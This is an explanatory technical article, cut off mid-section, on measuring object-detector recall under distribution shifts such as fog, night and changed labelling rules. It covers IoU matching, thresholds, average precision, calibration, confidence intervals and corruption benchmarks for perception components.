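# Evaluating object detectors under distribution shift: how recall changes and what that implies for perception components

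## Object detection, recall and distribution shift

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Its recall is the share of objects in the images that it finds. Developers usually measure recall on held-out images from the same collection as the training data, and recall often drops when the weather, time of day or location changes. The drop matters most when a machine, such as a self-driving car, acts on the boxes.

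Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large American collection of driving images. One of them, the mid-sized YOLO11m, found 55 percent of the 4,242 people in clear-day images not used in training. In 490 foggy images from another collection, ACDC, it found 45 percent (108 of 238). Its precision, the share of its "person" boxes that really held a person, fell only from 0.75 on clear days to 0.72 in fog. Checking only the boxes would therefore have revealed little of the decline, because a missed person has no box. The detector found 76 percent of cars in both sets.

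The 45 percent miss rate for people on a clear day covers every annotated person in single frames, however small or far away. It looks alarming, but it doesn't measure whether a car would have come near any of the people missed.

### From boxes to counts

Human annotators (or a simulator) supply the ground truth, which is a box and a class for every object that the detector should find. Evaluation software then compares the detector's boxes with these. It measures agreement by intersection over union, or IoU:

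IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / area that the two boxes cover together

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Under the usual rule, which *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) sets out, a detection is a true positive if its class is right, its IoU with an object is at least 0.5, and no earlier detection has been matched to that object. Any other detection is a false positive, or false alarm. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) makes explicit that this includes a second box on a pedestrian who already has one. An object with no matching detection is a false negative, or miss.

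An IoU threshold of 0.5 is stricter than it sounds, especially for small objects. If two boxes of the same size and width w are offset sideways by a distance d, their IoU is (w − d)/(w + d), which falls below 0.5 once d exceeds a third of w. The predicted box can therefore be off by up to 30 pixels for a car 90 pixels wide, but by only four for a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide. *Geometric Refinement and Distributional Alignment for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR Detection* (2026) reports a case of this with laser scans and three-dimensional boxes. The detector found 86 percent of people at an IoU threshold of 0.25, but the median IoU was 0.461, so at least half of those matches would fail at 0.5. Each failure counts as two errors, a false positive for the box and a miss for the person.

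The counts give three rates:

recall = true positives / (true positives + misses)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

miss rate = 1 − recall

Precision and recall do not use true negatives. In a medical test, a true negative is a healthy patient whom the test clears, and such patients can be counted. In detection, a true negative would be a box that the detector rightly did not draw, and every image has infinitely many of those, as *Fracture Detection in Wrist X-ray Images Using Deep Learning-Based Object Detection Models* (2021) points out. Detection therefore has no natural false positive rate, so evaluators report precision or the number of false alarms per image instead.

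To illustrate the counting, suppose a street scene contains four pedestrians, A to D, and a detector returns five "pedestrian" boxes.

| Box | Score | Best overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | A, IoU 0.81 | true positive |
| 2 | 0.78 | B, IoU 0.66 | true positive |
| 3 | 0.61 | A, IoU 0.58 | false positive (box 1 already has A) |
| 4 | 0.44 | C, IoU 0.55 | true positive |
| 5 | 0.31 | a litter bin | false positive |

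At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system discards boxes 4 and 5. Two of the four pedestrians have a match, so recall is 2/4 = 0.50, and two of the three remaining boxes are correct, so precision is 2/3 = 0.67. At a threshold of 0.3, the system keeps all five boxes, so recall rises to 3/4 = 0.75 and precision falls to 3/5 = 0.60. Pedestrian D has no box at any score, so the system cannot detect D at any threshold.

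If fog lowers the score of box 2 from 0.78 to 0.45 and changes nothing else, recall halves to 0.25 at a threshold of 0.5 but stays the same at 0.3. A recall figure therefore means little without its threshold and its IoU requirement (at an IoU of 0.6, pedestrian C would also count as a miss). Average precision, the usual headline score, pools results over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many people a system would miss at the single threshold it uses.

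### What can change between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. An in-distribution test set is held-out data from the same source as the training data, such as the clear-day images of Mahin and colleagues. A shifted test set is labelled data from other conditions, places or sensors, such as their fog images. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) note in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* that developers typically train and test detectors on a single source. The usual published score is therefore an in-distribution score.

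It helps to write recall as a weighted average. Divide the objects in a test set into slices, such as near and distant pedestrians. If slice k holds a share w_k of all the objects and the detector finds a fraction r_k of them, then

recall = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_n r_n

A shift can lower this sum by changing the r's, changing the w's, adding a slice absent from the training data, or changing what counts as an object.

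**Appearance.** Fog, darkness or a new camera changes how the same street looks, and recall falls. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, the older detector Faster R-CNN found 59 percent of people on clear days, 53 percent in fog and 39 percent at night. Fog makes the image unfamiliar to the detector and also hides objects. Experiments on detecting drones through artificial fog help separate these effects. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), recall fell steeply with fog for detectors trained only on clear images, but much more gradually once the training data included fog, so part of the loss came from unfamiliarity. But in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a detector with fog in half its training images still dropped from a mean average precision of 0.515 in clear air to 0.093 in the densest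 fog. Training probably can't recover some of the remaining loss, because the camera no longer records the drone.

A detector's recall can fall when the mix of objects changes, even if it finds each kind of object as well as before. A car that leaves the town centre for a fast rural road meets more of its pedestrians at a distance, where each covers only a few pixels. In *SynRailObs* (2025), a study of obstacles on railway lines, the mean average precision of four detectors fell from about 0.7 within 15 metres to between 0.42 and 0.48 at 60 to 75 metres. Occlusion has a similar effect. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* (2026) missed 3 percent of fully visible pedestrians and 27 percent of largely hidden ones. If one pedestrian in ten is largely hidden and the rest are fully visible, recall is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.73, or about 95 percent. If half are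 largely hidden, recall falls to 85 percent.

Recall can fall when a detector is used on kinds of object that were scarce or absent in its training data. If a company records its training drives on weekday mornings, when children are in school, and then sends the car past the school gate at three in the afternoon, the detector has to detect a kind of pedestrian it wasn't trained on. Real datasets usually contain some children, so the evidence concerns scarcity rather than complete absence. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that all 24 of the best-performing methods missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later found a much larger gap: across eight detectors, the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

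Scarcity may not explain the whole gap. Children are also smaller than adults, and detectors do worse on small boxes of any kind, so part of the gap would remain even if the training data included plenty of children. Li and colleagues included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, which removes the hardest cases but does not make children and adults the same size in the images. They also had to label more than 20,000 ages by hand. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) notes that common datasets have no age labels, and without them nobody can compute recall for children.

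Labelling rules can differ between datasets even when the street scenes are the same. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compares three driving datasets. Cityscapes gives the cyclist and the bicycle separate boxes. Waymo and nuImages put both in one box, but under different class names. A detector trained on Waymo will draw the larger box. If the rider's own box in Cityscapes fills 45 percent of that larger box, the IoU is 0.45, and the evaluation records a miss even though the detector found the cyclist.

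Changing a benchmark's labels can greatly change measured recall. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators label KITTI again, marking every visible object, which raised the count from 39,597 to 63,348. Many of the added objects lay in regions that the original labels excluded from evaluation. Average recall (recall averaged over several IoU thresholds) fell from 82.2 to 36.9 percent for RT-DETR-L, which was trained on the original labels. It rose from 50.7 to 61.7 percent for Grounding DINO, a general detector that takes the names of the objects to find as text. RT-DETR-L seems to have learned KITTI's original conventions about which objects to report, which the new labels do not follow, because harder objects alone should have lowered recall for both detectors. Expert reviewers estimated that the new labels still miss about 12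 percent of the visible objects.

The machine learning literature also classifies shifts by which probability distributions change. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) gives the standard definitions, where x is the image and y is the correct answer. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. Night driving is the usual example of covariate shift, a changed mix of objects is close to label shift, and a new labelling rule is concept shift. These categories fit real conditions only loosely. For example, a blank grey patch may hide a person in dense fog but not on a clear day, so fog changes P(y|x) as well as P(x).

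Real test sets seldom differ in only one way. The fog images in the opening case were taken in different places with a different camera, and a different team labelled them. The ten-point fall is real, but we can't tell from those two numbers how much of it the fog caused.

### The component and its operating conditions

A perception component is the part of a larger system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) distinguish the perception task, a function from each camera image to the correct set of boxes, from the component, which computes a function that should approximate it. A detector may be the whole component, or one part of it alongside a radar and software that tracks objects from frame to frame. In the second case, the component can still report a pedestrian that the detector misses.

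Whether a fall in recall counts against the component depends on its operational design domain (ODD). Following SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a system was designed, including any limits of weather, geography and time of day. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only in daylight, inside a fixed area, at no more than 25 mph. Guidance from the University of York also requires the vehicle to operate safely within its ODD, detect when it has left it, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. Developers who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the ODD may have to narrow it.

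The ODD and the training data do not necessarily cover the same conditions. If fog is within the ODD but was missing from training, poor recall in fog is a defect, and the makers must either fix it or remove fog from the ODD. If fog is outside the ODD, the main concern is whether the car detects it in time, since a road can be clear at one bend and foggy at the next.

How harmful a miss or a false alarm is also depends on the system. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out that for a driverless car, a false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, while a missed pedestrian can cause a collision, and the miss leaves no trace while the car is running. But raising recall has a practical limit. To keep misses to a fifth of objects at night, Taylor and colleagues had to accept between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, and a car could not drive if it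 braked for all of them. Salay and colleagues note that distance also matters, since either error may be hazardous close to the car and harmless far away.

When an attentive human is driving, a false alarm can be worse than a missed detection. The driver may well see a pedestrian the detector missed, but has little chance to undo a sudden stop for a shadow on a motorway with a lorry close behind. A walking aid for blind people is more like a driverless car, because its user can ignore a needless alert but may trip over an obstacle the aid missed. *ROD-Dataset* (Zandi, Azami and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared detectors for this use by recall, and the detector with the best mean average precision did not have the highest recall.

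*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a camera system that files records of children it detects at work. On 58 hand-labelled items, one setting gave a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.64, while a stricter one gave a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.90. A missed detection may leave a child at work, and a false record may lead to an inspection of someone who has done nothing wrong. The developers argue that the child-protection organisation they work with should decide how to balance these errors.

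## Measuring recall and comparing it across test sets

The common measures differ in how they handle the confidence threshold and the IoU requirement, so after a distribution shift a detector can score worse on one measure but not on another.

### Recall and average recall

With both settings written in, recall is

R(c, t) = objects matched at an IoU of at least t by a detection scoring at least c / all objects

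Recall at a fixed threshold comes closer than the other usual measures to what happens in a car, where the software runs at one threshold. It doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that covered every image with boxes would score well. Evaluators therefore need to report precision or false alarms per image alongside it.

Average recall (AR) removes the choice of IoU by averaging over it. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs whose evaluation rules much detection research follows, uses ten levels:

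AR = [R(0.50) + R(0.55) + … + R(0.95)] / 10

COCO also replaces the confidence threshold with a limit of 1, 10 or 100 detections per image, so a box can count however low its score (*Visual Semantic Information Pursuit*, 2019).

Average recall (AR) combines whether a detector finds an object with how tightly it draws the box. A detector that finds every pedestrian with an IoU of 0.68 passes four of the ten IoU thresholds, so its AR is 0.40. A detector that finds only half the pedestrians, but with an IoU of 0.93, passes nine thresholds for each one it finds, so its AR is higher, at 0.45.

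This is because researchers designed the measure for proposals, the candidate boxes that the first stage of some detectors passes to a classifier. *How good are detection proposals, really?* (2014) showed that some proposal methods with high recall at an IoU of 0.5 lost most of it at stricter thresholds. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (2015) then found that recall at 0.5 predicted the finished detector's performance poorly, while average recall predicted it well. Tight boxes matter a lot for proposals, but for emergency braking, a loose box around a pedestrian is far better than none.

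### Average precision

To compute average precision (AP), the software puts the detections from all images into one list, sorted by score. It works down the list and recalculates precision and recall after each box. AP is the area under the resulting curve:

AP = sum over n of (R_n − R_(n−1)) × P_n

Here R_n is recall after the first n boxes. P_n is the precision at that point, smoothed so that it never rises as recall grows, as Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) describe in *TIDE*. COCO's version averages the result over the same ten IoU levels.

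The street scene in the previous section had four pedestrians and five boxes, and the first, second and fourth boxes were correct. Recall rises to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 at those three boxes, where precision is 1, 1 and 0.75. AP is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

This calculation uses the scores only to order the boxes, so a change that preserves the order leaves AP the same even if it lowers recall at the threshold in use. If fog halves every score, the scores of the three correct boxes drop from 0.92, 0.78 and 0.44 to 0.46, 0.39 and 0.22. AP is still 0.69, but recall at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 0.50 to zero.

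This holds only if the change affects the whole test set equally. If half the images are foggy and half are clear, halving the scores in fog would push correct boxes from foggy images below false alarms from clear ones, and AP would fall. Testing on foggy images separately can therefore give a different impression of the same detector than testing on a mixed set.

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested how far AP and misses diverge by cutting single objects out of COCO photographs and placing them on other natural backgrounds. At a fixed threshold of 0.25, Faster R-CNN missed 227 percent more objects, yet it kept 89 percent of its original AP. This contrast is less striking than it looks, because a small miss rate can multiply while the detector keeps most of its recall. For example, a detector whose miss rate rose from 5 to 16 percent would also have about 227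 percent more misses, but it would keep 88 percent of its recall. It is therefore better to report the two miss rates than the relative increase.

Another problem is that COCO averages AP over several IoU levels, so a shift that only made boxes slightly looser could lower the headline score a good deal even if the detector missed no more people at an IoU of 0.5. When Bolya and colleagues scored one set of Mask R-CNN detections at several levels, AP fell from 61.7 at an IoU of 0.5 to 12.0 at 0.9.

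### Log-average miss rate

Pedestrian researchers usually plot miss rate against false positives per image (FPPI). They then summarise the curve at nine FPPI values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) gives the formula:

log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m_1 + ln m_2 + … + ln m_9) / 9]

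where m_i is the miss rate at the i-th value. This is a geometric mean, which low values pull down more than they would an ordinary average: miss rates of 0.40 and 0.10 average to 0.20 instead of 0.25.

Some earlier work reported the miss rate at only one point. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) used 0.1 FPPI as a reasonable working condition for a real system, while *Exploring Human Vision Driven Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2015) preferred the nine-point average as more stable. At 30 frames a second, 0.1 FPPI means three false pedestrians a second and 1 FPPI means thirty, before tracking software removes any. Part of the averaged range may therefore be useless for automatic braking.

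For the log-average miss rate, the evaluator also chooses thresholds separately for each test set, finding the one that produces each of the nine FPPI values. If all scores halve in fog, the nine thresholds halve too, and the log-average miss rate, like AP, stays the same. A car on the road cannot adjust its threshold this way, because it has no labels from which to compute FPPI.

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) also object to which pedestrians are counted. The standard "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons dataset includes people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 percent visible. It can leave out someone standing right in front of the car, and it consists mostly of distant people. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, eleven from each of four designs. They tested them separately on clearly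 visible people within about 22 metres, the distance a car needs to brake from 30 km/h, and counted only false alarms unrelated to any pedestrian. One design fell from second place on the usual measure to last on this one.

Some measures make the threshold explicit. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), for example, defines an error at a stated threshold that combines misses, false positives and loose boxes into one number. A developer who wants to know about missed pedestrians still has to separate the misses from the other errors.

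### Fixing the threshold before the test

To learn how many pedestrians a car will miss in fog, developers have to fix the detector's threshold before they see the results in fog. Choosing it afterwards uses information the car won't have and overstates the detector's performance. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents in beach videos, sets each model's threshold on separate validation data and keeps it fixed for the test.

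A detector can miss many more objects when its threshold was set on different data. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear days so that their detector missed no more than 20 percent of the objects in an average image. With the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36 percent at night. They also describe a 2023 study in which Oksuz and colleagues moved a version of Faster R-CNN from one driving dataset to another, keeping the thresholds tuned on the first. It missed 58 percent of objects, but only 13 percent of its boxes were wrong.

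Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, ran a small person detector on 1,650 COCO images, both clean and with 17 kinds of artificial degradation. They judged thresholds by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best threshold was about 0.27 on clean images and 0.05 on pixelated ones. Artificial fog hardly changed it, so lowering the threshold whenever conditions are bad is not a safe general rule for recovering lost recall.

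Across all the images, the clean-image threshold gave a recall of 0.512. Adjusting the threshold for each image raised recall to 0.566 but more than doubled false alarms per image, from 0.15 to 0.33. Average F1 across the conditions rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, still far below the 0.86 on clean images, so a badly placed threshold did not cause most of the loss in this experiment.

Recall at a very low threshold is still useful for diagnosis. The difference between it and recall at the frozen threshold is the share of objects that the detector boxed but the system then discarded.

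### Calibration under shift

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. If a detector stayed calibrated under a shift, a threshold of 0.5 would still discard only boxes that are more likely wrong than right. But the threshold would not keep recall constant, because a calibrated detector gives low scores to faint shapes in fog.

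In practice, detectors often don't stay calibrated under distribution shift. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection across domains, describes both high scores for wrong boxes and low scores for correct ones. The low scores reduce recall because the system discards the correct boxes. The effect of a shift on calibration also depends on its direction. In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), calibration deteriorated on shifted traffic images but improved where the shift had made the task easier.

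AP shows little about a detector's calibration. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), RetinaNet and FCOS had the same AP on medium-sized objects, but FCOS was better calibrated on them. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) reports that calibration can also vary with box size. A detector may therefore lose a different share of correct boxes at the same confidence threshold when a test set has smaller objects, even if the weather is identical.

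The simplest fix is to rescale the scores after training. Isotonic regression does this by fitting a non-decreasing curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. Taylor and colleagues report that Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) used it to cut the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0 on street scenes with artificial fog, though the fog still made the boxes less accurate. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), the same study found that isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR, a detector trained for calibration, by more than 7 points on COCO.

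However, rescaling can't improve recall much. Because the curve never reverses the order of two scores, applying a threshold of 0.5 to the rescaled scores is the same as applying some other threshold to the raw scores. For a single class, rescaling therefore recovers only objects that a different threshold would also have recovered. Such methods only change the scores of existing boxes, as *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) points out, so they cannot recover a pedestrian who has no box.

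The usual calibration measures are also computed only from the boxes a detector outputs. A detector that drew one correct box in a crowded square and scored it 1.0 would be perfectly calibrated despite missing every other object.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a more recent paper on 3D detectors for driving, reports that two training methods designed for 2D images did little to improve calibration, even on in-distribution data. The paper averages calibration errors over twelve thresholds between 0.05 and 0.60, which allows a fair comparison of methods. But a car's detector runs at only one threshold, and its calibration error there may differ from the average.

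### A change in the mix, or a change in ability

Overall recall is the average of the recall in each slice, weighted by the slice's share of the objects, so a change in the mix of objects can lower it even when the threshold is fixed. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of near pedestrians and 60 percent of far ones. If 20 percent of pedestrians are far away, recall is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88. If half are far away, recall falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775, a drop of 10.5 percentage points with no change in the detector.

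A change in the mix of near and far pedestrians can even hide an improvement. If a new version beats the old one at both distances, finding 97 percent of near pedestrians and 65 percent of far ones, its recall is still only 0.81 on a test set where half the pedestrians are far away. That looks worse than the old version's 0.88, which was measured on a set with fewer far pedestrians.

Usually the mix and the ability change together. Let w_k and r_k be the share and the recall of slice k in the first test set, and w′_k and r′_k in the second. Then

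R′ − R = sum of (w′_k − w_k) × r_k + sum of w′_k × (r′_k − r_k)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of ability. Suppose the second test set is foggy, half its pedestrians are far away, and the detector finds 90 percent of the near pedestrians and 45 percent of the far ones. Recall falls from 0.88 to 0.675, a loss of 20.5 percentage points. By the formula, 10.5 of those points come from the mix and 10 from ability.

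This split depends on the order of the calculation. If we change ability first and the mix second, 7 points go to ability and 13.5 to the mix, because losing recall on far pedestrians lowers overall recall more when they make up more of the test set. Anyone who reports a single percentage "due to fog" has chosen one of these orders, perhaps without noticing. It is safer to publish recall for each slice and then weight the slices by the mix expected in the operational design domain. Demographers do the same when they compare death rates in two countries with different age structures.

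Slices have to be narrow, because a broad slice can still contain a different mix of objects in each dataset. Objects labelled "far" might be mostly at 40 metres in one dataset and 80 in another. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted objects in unaltered COCO images by how typical the object was for the scene. Their detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. The unusual setting may explain some of that difference, but objects in odd places might also be smaller or more often hidden, and slicing by a single variable can't separate these explanations. The threshold matters within slices too, so *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports miss rates for groups of pedestrians at four thresholds between 0 and 0.75.

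Fog can also inflate measured recall. If annotators work from the foggy images, they can't label people they can't see, so the faintest pedestrians are missing from the ground truth and those that remain are easier to detect on average. Labels from another sensor, or from a clear image of the same scene, avoid this.

Summary scores for robustness also do not, by themselves, correct for a different mix of objects between test sets. Relative performance under corruption divides the score on corrupted images by the score on clean ones. Effective robustness compares the score on a shifted test set with the score predicted from performance on the clean one.

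### Different labelling rules

The sum over slices assumes that both test sets define an object in the same way. Riders and previously unlabelled regions break that assumption, as the previous section described, and so do rules about what to ignore, though less visibly. In *WiderPerson* (2019), a pedestrian dataset, evaluators ignore riders, crowds and partly visible people, so these count neither as misses when overlooked nor as false alarms when detected. If a second dataset counted partly visible people, the same detector would have lower recall on the same street.

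Annotation rules can also vary within one dataset. *A Strong and Reproducible Object Detector with Only Public Datasets* (2023) notes that COCO's annotators sometimes drew one box around a bunch of bananas and sometimes one around each banana. If a detector boxes five bananas separately and the ground truth has a single box for the bunch, the evaluation will probably count one miss and five false positives. Rules also differ between companies that build perception systems. One practitioner interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) said that "every company follows their own guideline".

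The relabelling by Penquitt and colleagues suggests that recall is much easier to compare across datasets when it is measured only on large, unambiguous objects. Their annotators increased the number of labelled objects by 40 percent on COCO but only 5 percent on Cityscapes, and most of the additions were small, hidden or crowded. When Penquitt and colleagues kept only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators clearly agreed on, the number of missing labels on KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961. However, such a comparison leaves out distant pedestrians.

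### Sorting the errors

It is also hard to tell from a fall in recall what went wrong. TIDE, the toolkit by Bolya and colleagues, sorts a detector's errors into six types by their overlap with the ground truth.

| Error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Classification | A box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Localisation | A box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class |
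| Both | A box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class |
| Duplicate | A box fits an object that a higher-scoring box already has |
| Background | A box has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every object |
| Missed | An object has no match, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it |

The toolkit measures the effect of each error type by correcting all errors of that type and recording how much AP rises. For Mask R-CNN on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5, correcting missed objects raises AP by 7.0 points, correcting poorly localized boxes by 6.2 and correcting wrong classes by 3.3. Each correction starts from the original results. An older COCO tool corrected one type after another, which inflated the measured effect of whichever type it corrected last.

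The distinction matters for a perception component because the failures have different consequences. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the pedestrian counts as a miss, but a car may still brake for the detected object. A shift that mainly raises classification errors may therefore do less harm than the fall in recall suggests.

TIDE has limits here. Its weights are changes in AP, so they don't depend on the threshold, and halving every score would leave all six unchanged. Some of the errors it counts are also labelling mistakes. Bolya and colleagues examined the 100 most confident "background" errors and found that 50 came from bad annotations. The error types also don't show which part of the detector failed. *What's in the Black Box?* traced most of TIDE's localisation errors to the part that classifies objects, although the name "localisation" suggests the part that places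 the boxes.

When recall falls at a fixed threshold, developers can start to explain the drop by separating missed objects whose box scored too low from those with no adequate box. Zlotnikov and colleagues made a similar comparison for their transplanted objects. Against the least typical backgrounds, the share of objects with any box at an IoU of 0.5 or more fell by 22.5 percent, while the average score of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3 percent. Lowering the threshold therefore recovered only part of the lost recall.

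### Sampling error

Recall on a test set is an estimate, and another sample of streets would give another figure. If the detector's success on each object is independent of its success on the others, the 95 percent confidence interval for a recall r measured on n objects is approximately

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

For a recall of 93 percent on 10,000 boxes, that is 0.5 points either way.

This formula fails when a detector misses nothing, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among n independent objects is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, so a developer who sees no misses can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 3/n. To show at this confidence level that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 independent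 pedestrians without a miss.

Of Feifel and colleagues' 44 detectors, 37 missed none of the 348 nearby pedestrians at a very low threshold, and the other seven missed one each. A detector with no misses in 348 could still have a true miss rate of almost 0.9 percent, so a difference of one miss is no reason to prefer one of these detectors to another.

The larger difficulty is that objects in driving data are rarely independent. A camera records the same pedestrian in frame after frame, and a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. (Such runs of misses also matter for the car's behaviour.) Suppose the 10,000 boxes come from 200 tracks, each of which follows one pedestrian through 50 frames. If the correlation between frames of a track is ρ and each track has m frames, the effective sample size is

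n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.8 = 40.2, so the 10,000 boxes give the same precision as about 250 independent ones. The interval around 93 percent recall widens from ±0.5 to about ±3.2 points.

Longer recordings of the same people barely increase the effective sample size. One frame from each of the 200 tracks would already give a sample of 200, and with ρ = 0.8, no number of extra frames could raise the effective sample size above 250. Exceeding that limit would require recording more pedestrians.

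Correlation weakens the 3/n rule in the same way. Zero misses in these 10,000 boxes would bound the miss rate at 0.03 percent if the boxes were independent. But ρ cannot be estimated from data with no misses, so it is prudent to count only the 200 tracks, which gives a bound of 1.5 percent.

### Resampling, and testing a difference

Developers seldom know the correlation in advance, and pedestrians also share streets, weather and cameras. The bootstrap gets around this by drawing new samples from the data. For clustered data, it works on whole scenes or tracks:

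1. Draw as many scenes as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute recall on all the objects in the drawn scenes, at the frozen threshold.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

*RipBench* computes its intervals by drawing whole videos from the 71 in its test set, because models tended to succeed or fail on a whole video at once. Drawing single frames would have treated near-identical frames as independent evidence and made the intervals too narrow.

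The right unit to resample depends on where the correlation lies. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of AI systems that predict video, had 27,000 trials from 704 videos of 352 actors. Resampling videos captured nearly all of the dependence, and resampling at a coarser level only widened the intervals. For driving data, the unit could be the track, the scene or the whole drive. If the intervals keep growing from one level to the next, resampling at the finer level has missed some correlation.

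To compare recall in clear weather and fog, a developer should calculate a confidence interval for the difference. The separate intervals for each condition can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant, so checking whether they overlap is too crude.

If the two test sets show different streets, each round of the bootstrap draws scenes from each set separately and subtracts one recall from the other. If they show the same scenes, for instance with and without artificial fog, each round should draw a scene together with all its versions. Becker and colleagues did this when they resampled their 1,650 original images. An intrinsically hard scene then lowers both recalls, so much of the variation cancels out and the interval for the difference is usually much narrower. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) applies the same pairing to two models, comparing them on identical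 draws of source footage.

A sign-flip test is an alternative for paired data. If the condition made no difference, each scene's change in recall would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test randomly flips the signs of these changes many times and counts how often the average change is at least as large as the one observed. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) applies the test to 30 object classes instead of scenes.

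Unpaired comparisons need a lot of data. With two sets of 200 tracks like those above, the interval for the difference is about 4.5 points either way. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 4,000 tracks in each condition.

The fog images used by Mahin and colleagues contained only 238 people, compared with 4,242 in the clear-day images. If each person's detection were independent, the confidence interval for YOLO11m's ten-point fall in recall would be about 3 to 16 points. Detections of people walking in groups through the same fog are not independent, and if clustering cut the effective sample size by more than half, the interval would include zero.

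All these intervals treat the detector as fixed, which is right for a developer who will install that exact model. A claim about a design or training method must also account for random variation between training runs. In *RipBench*, retraining the same models from three random starting points shifted AP at an IoU of 0.5 by 0.02 to 0.03.

Resampling can't account for conditions missing from the data. If all the foggy footage comes from one morning's drive, the track-level interval reflects only how recall might vary across pedestrians that morning, because the sample has no other foggy days.

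## Tests that alter the images: corruptions, modelled fog and simulation

A developer whose test set has too few foggy images can use software to add fog to the clear ones. The software changes one condition in every image but leaves the scene and its labels unchanged, and the detector then runs on both versions at the same threshold. Because both versions contain the same pedestrians at the same distances, every slice in the formula from the previous section keeps its share of the objects. The effect of the mix is therefore zero, and the whole change in recall comes from the alteration.

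Pairing the images also shows which objects the detector lost. Suppose it finds 800 of 1,000 pedestrians in the clear images and 700 in the foggy versions. It may have lost 100 people, or lost 130 and found 30 it had missed before. Two unrelated test sets would give only the totals, but paired images let the developer identify the lost pedestrians and check whether they were far away, half hidden or dressed in grey.

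The obvious worry is that the result holds for the fog that the software draws, and a detector may respond differently to real fog.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for this kind of test in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They adapted 15 image corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark for image classifiers to work on images of any size. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression, each at five severities. Michaelis and colleagues applied all 75 combinations to the test images of COCO, PASCAL VOC (another collection of everyday photographs) and Cityscapes. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a detector copes with something new.

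Two numbers summarise the results. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the score P over all corruptions c and severities s, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides that average by the score on clean images:

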